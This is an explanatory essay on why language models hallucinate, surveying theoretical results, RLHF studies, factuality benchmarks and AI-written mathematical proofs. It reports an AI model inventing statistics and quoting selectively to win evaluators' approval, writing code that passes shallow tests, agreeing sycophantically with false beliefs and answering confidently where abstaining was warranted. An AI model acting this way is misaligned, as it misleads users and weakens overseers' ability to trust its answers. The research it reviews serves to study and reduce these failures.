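Kalai and colleagues distinguish two ways for a model to be poor. The model's design may be unable to represent the pattern at all, or it may be able to but training hasn't found a good fit. They illustrate the former with trigram models, a common design in the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model has to complete these sentences:

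- "She lost it and was completely out of ..."
- "He lost it and was completely out of ..."

The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both sentences, so it gives each ending the same probability in both. If the two sentences are equally common and the model chooses between these endings, it gets half of them wrong, however much text its developers train it on.

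Modern models have similar difficulty counting letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave answers as high as 6 and 7. The question contains the word, so no fact is missing. But models process text in tokens, which often contain several letters. A model may receive this word as D, EEP, SEE and K, a form in which the individual letters are not directly visible.

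DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, counts letters reliably by spelling out the word and checking each letter. Kalai and colleagues take this as evidence that the other model's problem was poor representation, assuming that both had similar training data. The remedy therefore depends on the cause of the error. Better reasoning can fix a miscounted letter, but it can't recover a birthday that nobody recorded. A search engine may not help with counting letters, though it can supply a birthday if someone has published it.

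Kalai and colleagues list further causes. Some questions are too hard for any computer to answer in practice, such as what a securely encrypted message contains. Others differ too much from the training text. A model that has often seen the riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead may do worse on an unusual version. Models also repeat falsehoods in their training text, and approval-based training can add errors.

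### How far the theorems reach

Vempala, one of the researchers behind the paper, describes the work as entirely theoretical in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The birthday and letter-counting trials illustrate the theory but don't test it, because they used finished chatbots, while the theorems concern models that still have the calibration they had after pretraining. A direct test would compare pretrained models' error rates with the singleton rates in their training data.

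The theorems also give only a minimum error rate. Suppose a model has narrowed a birthday down to the correct date and one wrong date, and gives each a probability of 50%. It fails on only 0.14% of the "is it valid?" test, because it recognises 363 of the 364 wrong dates as wrong. It is also perfectly calibrated at the threshold (δ = 0). The lower bound in Theorem 1 is then 0, but the model still gives the wrong date half the time.

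This gap matters for oversight because it includes some of the most convincing errors. A common misconception, or a confusion between two people with the same name, can produce one plausible wrong answer among many implausible ones. The test samples wrong answers uniformly, so the plausible one barely affects the error rate. A low error rate on the test doesn't guarantee that a model rarely gives plausible wrong answers.

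Another weakness of the analysis by Kalai and colleagues is how it handles long reasoning. They say that it applies to reasoning models too, and formally it does, but it treats a whole response as one unit, which is an error if it contains at least one falsehood. As they acknowledge, a biography with a single wrong date counts the same as one that is invented from start to finish. The theorems don't describe how a mistake in the third step of a proof affects the next thirty steps. They are also hard to apply when an answer can take many forms, because someone would have to estimate how many valid responses and how many plausible wrong ones there are.

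The most important restriction on the theorems is that they explain why errors appear in pretraining but don't rule out removing them later. Developers can train a model further so that it says "I don't know" more often than its training text did, which breaks the calibration the theorems rely on. Kalai and colleagues argue separately that hallucinations survive this stage largely because scoring rewards guessing.

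### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue more broadly in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no training method, design or amount of data can eliminate hallucination, whether or not the model is calibrated.

One formal definition of hallucination treats a language model as a computable function, meaning that a program can work out its output for any input in a finite time. It represents the truth as another computable function, *f*, which gives exactly one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, however many examples it has trained on, its output differs from that of *f* on at least one input.

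The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of all the models in question, at every stage of their training, and a list of all possible inputs. A small version with yes-or-no questions looks like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
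| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

The true answer to each question is the opposite of the answer on the diagonal, so model 0 is wrong on question 0, model 1 is wrong on question 1, and so on. Since the list includes every model at every stage, each one is wrong on at least one question.

Xu and colleagues then strengthen the result by making the correct answer to each question differ from the outputs of all the models up to that row, which is possible when answers can be any string of text. Model 2, for example, is then wrong on question 2 and every question after it, so each model is wrong on infinitely many questions. The argument also works for a list of one model, so for any computable model there is some set of correct answers that it fails to learn.

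The proof's weak point is that it defines the correct answers so as to contradict the models' answers. The proof shows that no model can learn every possible *f*, but it doesn't show that a model must fail on the particular facts people ask about, such as capital cities or drug interactions, because those facts don't depend on the model's answers.

A model can make errors on infinitely many inputs and still make them rarely. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this distinction in its title. There are infinitely many possible inputs, but people will only type a finite number of them, and most are extremely improbable. If a finite list covers 99.9% of what users ask and a system answers everything on it correctly, its error rate is at most 0.1%, even if it is wrong about all the rest. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats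 the diagonal argument and concludes from the infinite number of errors that hallucination is pervasive, but that doesn't follow without knowing how often those inputs come up.

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that confident wrong answers are inevitable with a simple counterexample. A system could use a database to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold, use a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, as long as the database was correct.

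This system still hallucinates by Xu and colleagues' definition, which allows only one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" is an error unless *f* itself gives that answer. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether abstention counts as a failure. Xu and colleagues show that no general problem solver can answer everything correctly. Kalai and colleagues show that a system can avoid saying false things if it is allowed to abstain, and the two results are compatible. Kalai and colleagues' result is more relevant to an overseer, because an open "I don't know" can't become an undetected error.

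The counterexample proves that such a system can exist, but the system lacks most of what makes language models useful. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work on this trade-off. It shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. OpenAI's summary of the research for a general audience, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain.

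The database can easily abstain because a question is either in it or not. A general language model has no such list, so its developers need some other sign that an answer is likely to be wrong. The model's probabilities don't always provide one, because a wrong answer can have exactly the same probability as the right one, as in the example with two candidate dates.

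## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

A pretrained model gives some wrong answers, and developers then train it further on human approval. This training can make the remaining errors harder to catch, even if it doesn't teach the model to persuade anyone. Reviewers reject the errors they notice, so the errors they miss make up a larger share of those that remain.

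### Selection by approval

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Fifty answers are correct, and the reviewer approves 90% of them. Another 40 are visibly wrong, and the reviewer approves 10% of them. The remaining 10 are subtly wrong, and the reviewer approves 90% of them because they look just like correct answers. The reviewer therefore approves 13 of the 50 wrong answers (4 visibly wrong and 9 subtly wrong), a false positive rate of 26%.

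A developer now keeps only the approved answers and trains the model to answer in the same proportions. The approved answers are 45 correct, 4 visibly wrong and 9 subtly wrong, so accuracy rises from 50% to about 78%. But most of the remaining errors are now subtle, and the same reviewer, judging new answers by the same standards, accepts about 65% of them. The developer can repeat the process:

| Rounds of selection | Correct answers | False positive rate | Undetected errors as a share of all answers |
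|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 26.0% | 13.0% |
| 1 | 77.6% | 65.4% | 14.7% |
| 2 | 82.7% | 86.2% | 15.0% |
| Limit | 83.3% | 90.0% | 15.0% |

Accuracy never exceeds 83.3%, because the reviewer approves subtle errors as often as correct answers, and selecting for approval can't change the ratio between them. Undetected errors become slightly more common, because one in six of the answers that replace visibly wrong ones is subtly wrong. But the share of approved answers that are wrong falls from 22% to 17%.

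Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but by degrees. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which training maximises reward while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The trained model then gives answer *y* with probability

π<sub>new</sub>(*y*) = π<sub>old</sub>(*y*) · e<sup>β*r*(*y*)</sup> / *Z*,

where π<sub>old</sub> is the probability before training, *r* is the reward, β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with the same reward keep the same ratio, like the correct answers and subtle errors above. But if subtle errors earn more than correct answers, perhaps because an invented quotation impresses the raters, they become more common relative to correct answers. Accuracy can then fall while approval rises.

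### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether ordinary RLHF makes models mislead real people. They call the effect "unintended sophistry". In most earlier experiments, researchers had built misleading models on purpose, for example by prompting them to deceive people or by using rewards that were easy to exploit.

The experiments used two tasks. In the reading task, the model had to choose between two possible answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, then argue for its choice. In the programming task, a solution counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem. Llama-2-7B did the reading task and Deepseek-Coder-7B did the programming task. Each model had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

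For the reading task, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model, which learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and a general one, which learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to prompts the users write. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so the model earned the reward if its program passed the two simplest tests.

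In the reading task, 35 freelancers evaluated the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. In the programming task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Nobody told either group whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
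|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. It fell by 1.8 points under the general reward, according to figures in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how rewards shape models. The evaluation error rate, which counts both wrong answers that evaluators accepted and correct answers that they didn't, reached 58.5% in one case, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

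The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rise can't be due to the model getting the easier questions right. The reading task had only two options, so the model must have picked the same wrong answer both times, and the difference lay in how it argued for that answer.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort. Most evaluators, between 71% and 90% depending on the reward, made more mistakes on the model after RLHF.

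### What the misleading answers looked like

Before RLHF, the reading-comprehension model often argued badly for its wrong answers. In one case it started by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After RLHF it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. For a question about open-access publishing, it supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. It also quoted the passage selectively, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked the quotations.

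In the programming task, wrong programs the model wrote before RLHF typically failed the evaluator's first test, while those it wrote after RLHF could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. Evaluators accepted one such program although it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, but easily found the error in the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3%. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read. Evaluators therefore relied more on their own tests, which these programs tended to pass.

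Wen and colleagues also tried a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger, but it did little better than chance on programs written by the RLHF-trained model. Tools for catching deliberate deception may therefore do little to catch errors that became convincing through ordinary training.

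### How far to trust the result

Llama-2-7B dates from 2023 and is very weak by current standards. A stronger model could argue more convincingly for wrong answers, but it could also give fewer of them, so it isn't clear which way using Llama-2-7B biases the result.

The evaluators also had only three minutes per question, and a passage of 5,000 tokens takes most people around a quarter of an hour to read. This helps explain why they made so many mistakes even before RLHF. It doesn't explain why they made more afterwards, since the limit stayed the same, but with an hour per question they might have caught many of the invented quotations.

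The programming part of the experiment trained the model on a stand-in for human approval rather than on human ratings. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another, so it imitated these evaluators reasonably well.

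Other researchers found a more serious problem when they tried to build on the work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the reward models in the reading task scored answers without the passage. They received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

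The language model saw only the beginning of the passage during RLHF. The critics used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified about 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. When the critics reran the original code, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. Because the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, it could earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively.

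The critics then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. This is good evidence that RLHF can make a model more accurate when the reward model has the information it needs to judge the answers.

The rerun by Chandna and colleagues is weaker evidence that RLHF doesn't make errors more convincing. It covered only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators, so they couldn't measure a false positive rate. They also ran a version with the new model and prompts but the old, shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model couldn't improve, but it may not explain the original fall in accuracy. Nobody knows whether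 people would have found the new arguments more convincing.

The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model's programs were limited to 384 tokens. The critics suspect that this limit encouraged dense code that evaluators found hard to read, but they didn't test this.

According to the critics, Wen and co-workers replied that the limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators also have limited information. This reply has some merit, since the research is about overseers who can't read everything, and a reward model trained on their ratings would reflect what they missed. But the original paper presents its setup as standard RLHF and doesn't mention the shortened passages. A developer would normally make sure a model could read the text it had to answer questions about.

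The two results are consistent if training teaches the model the easiest way to win approval. That is to be right when the model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it, and only to sound right when neither is possible. The results differ in the share of answers that are undetected errors, which is the error rate times the false positive rate. In the original experiment under the general reward, this share rose from roughly 22% to 35%. In the corrected version, it would have fallen from about 24% to 20% even if the false positive rate had risen just as much, because the model made so many fewer errors.

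Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed systems, but through training on feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from hired annotators.

### Pressure to please

Sycophancy is the clearest example of a bias that models can learn from human ratings, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

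Shapira and colleagues worked out when raters' preference for agreement makes a model more sycophantic. In the usual kind of reward model, the difference in reward between two answers is the log-odds that a rater prefers the first to the second, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of raters who prefer the first. Whether the model becomes more sycophantic therefore depends on how strongly raters prefer an answer as well as how often.

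Suppose a user holds a false belief, and the model can give one correction or any of ten equally common answers that agree with the user. For nine of these, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction, which gives it a reward advantage of +0.41 in log-odds. The tenth is so bad that only 1% prefer it, which gives −4.60. The average is −0.09, so the correction has a slightly higher reward than the average agreeing answer, and very light training would make the model agree a little less. Stronger training would make it agree more, because it favours the answers with the highest rewards, which are the nine that most raters prefer to the correction.

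Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score answers higher for agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a hint of a false belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward.

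They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic and spread falsehoods, while on the other prompts it reduced both. In the case they checked, the model was more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before.

It is less clear why raters favour agreement. They may like an answer that feels supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as on Chatbot Arena. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and haven't tested it.

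They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. But applying the penalty requires knowing which beliefs are false, which is hardest on the subjects overseers know least about.

Sycophancy also undermines the common practice of checking an answer by challenging it. In experiments described in *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), a casually assertive objection persuaded the model 84.5% of the time, and it moved models away from correct answers as well as incorrect ones. If an overseer asks "Are you sure?" and the model apologizes, the apology is weak evidence that the original answer was wrong.

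### Training for warmth

Much of what RLHF changes is style. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then rambled about the governor of Florida and John McCain. A model trained with RLHF just answers the question, which makes the answer easier to check.

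But changing a model's style can also affect its accuracy. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, and tested them on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

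The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task, and the warm models' rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, well above this average.) The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when they said they were sad. But the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a developer who looked only at those tests would probably have missed the problem.

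When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, the error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', so training in general didn't cause the warm models' extra errors. Simply instructing a model to be warm also led to more errors, but less consistently.

The study didn't use human ratings as a reward or test whether people find warm wrong answers more convincing, so it covers only part of how training on human approval could lead to errors. If raters prefer warm answers, training on their ratings could make a model less accurate even if nobody rewards an answer for being false.

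### Rewarding checked results

Developers can avoid relying on human approval where a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code or comparing a number with an answer key. Wen and colleagues tried this by rewarding their models for answers that were actually correct. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the original rewards. In programming, the evaluators' confidence also became better calibrated. In the reading task, though, the reward covered only the choice of answer, so training did not encourage good explanations, and the model's explanations often left evaluators unsure.

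Rewarding a model for passing checks works only as well as the checks catch errors. In the main programming experiment, the reward came from automatic tests, but two tests were too few. A program that fails on 10% of inputs passes two randomly chosen tests 81% of the time and 34 tests about 3% of the time. But a program that fails on only one input in a thousand passes all 34 tests about 97% of the time. Training then rewards it as much as a correct program, so errors that the tests don't cover survive.

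Models can also exploit the check. *The Policy Cliff* lists test manipulation among the problems with rule-based rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that a model may learn to write a wrong answer in the right format, or a long chain of reasoning that looks impressive but doesn't work anything out. Some developers score each step to prevent this, but a model can then learn to write steps that each look plausible even though the whole derivation is invalid. A human reader who checks the derivation step by step could easily accept it too.

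Many fuzzy tasks can't be checked automatically. No test can establish whether a literature review weighs its sources fairly, for example, so a developer training a model to write literature reviews has to rely on somebody's judgement.

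## Have wrong answers become rarer or harder to catch as models improved?

The best recent models give far fewer wrong answers to short factual questions than the models of a year earlier. It is much less clear whether people catch a larger or smaller share of the remaining errors, because most benchmarks count errors without measuring whether people can find them.

### Wrong answers in place of no answers

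In 2024 the trend looked worse. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. Some models had only been pretrained. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, many with human feedback.

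The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another city, answered science questions, and transformed information, for example by rescheduling an agenda. The researchers asked every question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. A program sorted these into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The avoidant category includes abstentions, ethical refusals and text that doesn't answer the question.

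Later models in each family got more questions right. But they also tended to get more wrong, because they avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. Zhou and colleagues measure this with the ratio

*i* / (*a* + *i*),

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers and *a* the number of avoidant ones. If a model fails to answer 40 questions correctly, and it gives a wrong answer to 30 of them and avoids 10, the ratio is 75%. Zhou and colleagues call a high ratio "ultracrepidarian", a word for people who give opinions on things they know nothing about.

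Nine of the raw models had a counterpart with the same pretraining plus further training, so the researchers could separate the effect of further training from that of size. The further-trained versions avoided answering much less often and gave many more wrong answers. Size also contributed, since wrong answers became more common as the raw models got larger.

Zhou and colleagues found that models made more errors on harder questions but for the most part didn't avoid them more often, as a cautious system would. To measure difficulty, they asked people how hard they expected questions to be, and placed the questions on a scale from 0 to 100 that estimates how many people would fail. The models also made errors on easy questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The paper describes models that can add 50-digit numbers but fail when given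 "Add 3913 and 92", though they succeed with "3913 + 92 =". Someone who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers has little reason to check a four-digit sum.

In a second study, people marked the models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often marked wrong answers as correct, even on questions they could recognise as hard. The exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where people missed few errors because the answers are simple to check.

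The fall in avoidance overstates any decline in admissions of ignorance, because many of the raw models' avoidant outputs were text that nobody could read as an answer. When further-trained models did avoid a question, they were more likely to say that they didn't know, although this wasn't consistent. The models therefore learned to produce answers without learning when to withhold them, rather than losing an earlier ability to abstain. Overseers are still worse off, because they might accept a readable wrong answer but wouldn't accept gibberish.

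The participants were mostly non-experts recruited online, so specialists might have caught more errors. The study also left out models that use tools or write out their reasoning, which most leading models now do. It plots people's mistakes by question difficulty rather than by the age of the model, so it shows that people miss many errors, but not that they miss a larger share of newer models' errors.

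Zhou and colleagues suspect that the trend arose because developers wanted high benchmark scores and answers that looked diligent, and usually penalised hedging in training. If so, training with other aims could reverse the trend.

### Fewer wrong answers about obscure facts

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent benchmark, which their company, Artificial Analysis, built from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One question is about the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as wrong. The models can't use tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades the results.

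The benchmark's hallucination rate is almost the same ratio as the one Zhou and colleagues use:

*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*),

where *p* is the number of partially correct answers and *a* the number of questions the model declined. Zhou and colleagues had no category for partially correct answers, and including them makes the rate slightly lower. The benchmark also has a net score, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. Declining a question neither adds nor subtracts anything.

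A model can lead on accuracy and still give wrong answers to most of the questions it doesn't get right, instead of declining them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, 67.2%. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions, and its hallucination rate was 72.6%. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 67 right; of the other 33, it answered 24 wrongly and 2 partly correctly, and declined 7.

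Fable 5.1 answered more of the questions than Claude Fable 5, the model before it. The share it got right rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the share it got wrong rose from about 22.0% to 23.8%. Because the two increases were equal, the net score (right minus wrong) stayed at about 43.

But the hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to how many wrong answers a model gives, because it covers only the questions the model didn't get right. The table shows results per 100 questions. Several figures are calculated from the published ones, and rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

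| Model | Version of the benchmark | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | original | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | original | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | revised | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | revised | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

Claude 4.1 Opus, from 2025, has a much lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.1, but it gave more wrong answers because it answered far fewer questions correctly. The "Wrong" column is therefore the better measure of how often a model gives a false answer.

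The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions that had become too easy for models but kept the same formula for the hallucination rate. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on this version too, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54 to Fable's 46. Carbon gets about nine fewer questions right and 17 fewer wrong.

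OpenAI's models have also improved. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Whatever Sol's accuracy was, Astra gave at least 45% fewer wrong answers, because it left fewer questions without a right answer and answered a much smaller share of those wrongly. A model can therefore learn to decline more questions without giving fewer right answers.

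Cautious models can answer fewer questions correctly, though. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the revised benchmark, at 4%, but it isn't among the three models with the highest net scores, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have no hallucinations and a net score of 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models when Jackson and colleagues published the benchmark in November 2025.

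Progress hasn't been steady either. GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 had a year earlier. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro beat the accuracy of Grok 4, the previous leader, by 14 points and had a net score of 13. This means it got about 53 of every 100 questions right and gave wrong answers to about 40 of the other 47. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got only 16% right but had a hallucination rate of 26%. A developer can improve a model's accuracy without making it more likely to abstain when it would otherwise be wrong, and vice versa.

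These figures probably overstate how often the models err in everyday use, because Artificial Analysis checked that its questions were hard enough by trying them on models from many developers. It also tells models to abstain when unsure, while Zhou and colleagues used everyday prompts, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

### Would a reader catch them?

AA-Omniscience has no human readers, so it measures how often models give wrong answers, not how often people believe those answers. For short facts, the error rates are still useful evidence about undetected errors, because a reader can't accept more wrong answers than the model gives. On the original questions, GPT-5 gave 49 wrong answers per 100 and Fable 5.1 gave 24. Undetected errors could have become more common only if readers were more than twice as likely to miss an error from Fable 5.1 as one from GPT-5.

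If wrong answers have become harder to catch, the answers themselves are unlikely to be the cause. "28.0 million Btu" is no more convincing from a new model than from an old one. With either model, a reader who isn't an expert on coke will catch the error only by looking up the value.

Readers could catch fewer wrong answers as models improve, because people have less reason to check a model that is usually right. Suppose a reader checks half of GPT-5's answers, then switches to Fable 5.1 and stops checking. The reader would miss about 25 errors per 100 questions before the switch and 24 after it, losing nearly all the benefit of the better model. A reader who never checked Gemini 4 Carbon's answers would accept only about five errors per 100 questions, though that figure comes from a slightly different set of questions.

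This reasoning works when the answer is a date or a number, because the model has little room to argue for it. Longer answers can vary in how convincing they are. For example, Wen and colleagues found that their model began to invent statistics to support its wrong answers.

### Proofs that look right

Mathematical proofs are a good test of longer work, because a proof is either valid or not, but a reader may have to follow all of it to find out. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) asked GPT-5 to prove five new conjectures in their field, submodular maximisation, which studies how to choose the best set of items when the items can partly replace one another, as a tablet can partly replace a computer. For each conjecture, they gave the model one or two relevant papers but no hints. They meant the problems to be easy enough for a strong student to solve within a day, but the fifth was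 harder than they expected.

GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three of the five problems. For one of these, it derived a different result from the one Feldman and Karbasi had conjectured, and they checked it and found that it was correct and refuted their conjecture. Its proofs for the other two problems looked plausible and even convincing at first, and only a detailed examination revealed deep flaws.

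The successful proofs also had faults. In the first problem, GPT-5 cited a "standard mask bound". Feldman and Karbasi knew of no bound by that name, though the result GPT-5 drew from it was correct. The model also used an inequality without checking that its condition held, and omitted one of the properties that another step depends on. The proof was still sound, but a reviewer who relied on such warning signs might have rejected it, even though two unsound proofs had looked plausible at first.

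GPT-5 took less than three minutes to write its answer to the first problem. Checking answers took so much work that Feldman and Karbasi tested only one model on five conjectures, and this small sample is the main weakness of their evidence.

In early 2026, a larger group of mathematicians set a harder test called First Proof, made up of ten research-level problems from different specialities. According to The Sociable, the organisers tried the problems on models such as GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink. The models offered a confident proof for every problem, but experts found only two of the ten sound.

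OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same problems. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish on such problems without expert review, and the company's own experience supports this. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of its ten proofs were likely to be correct. It had also been confident in another proof, which it came to consider wrong only after outsiders had read it.

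Human help may explain part of the difference between two out of ten and five out of ten. OpenAI's researchers sometimes prompted the model as it worked, whereas First Proof's rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI.

For a later round, the organisers paid experts to grade proofs from ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems built by university groups. Scientific American reports that the graders met at Harvard for two days of intensive review, whereas reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. Lauren Williams, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, called grading an AI-generated solution "kind of a painful, thankless task". The organisers found enough experts for a small number of problems, but it would be hard to do the same for every proof that a model can write in a few minutes.

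Important results do attract reviewers. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than *n*, but the model found arrangements in which it grows at least as fast as *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> for a fixed δ greater than 0. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians. Nine of them signed a 19-page companion paper, and one, Will Sawin, later showed that δ could be 0.014. This is about as good as human checking gets, and it took nine researchers to check one result.

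### When a program checks the proof

Mathematicians can avoid much of this work by having the model write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. Confident prose or a familiar-looking argument doesn't affect the result of the check.

OpenAI took this route later in 2026 with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten results that each solve a long-standing open problem or make substantial progress on one. According to noze, an Italian company that examined the files, the results come with Lean certificates, so a reader has to check the formal statements instead of 249 pages of mathematics. The files were marked "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

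Formal checking also changes what happens when a model fails. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and found a counterexample to another, while the other four models resolved none. Astra's other 66 attempts used up their budgets without a verified submission.

The success rate was 2 out of 68 in *FrontierMath Erdős* and 2 out of 10 in the first round of First Proof, but the conjectures were different, so the rates are weak evidence of which models are better. For an overseer, the more important difference is that the eight failures in First Proof looked like successes until experts read them, while all 66 in *FrontierMath Erdős* were plain to see.

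In its failed attempts, Astra kept working until the budget ran out, rather than concluding that a conjecture was beyond it and abstaining. Each of these attempts cost between $545 and $572 at Astra's actual prices, more than the evaluators recorded, because they had metered its spending at an older model's lower rates. The external check exposed the failures, so they don't show whether Astra could have recognised them on its own.

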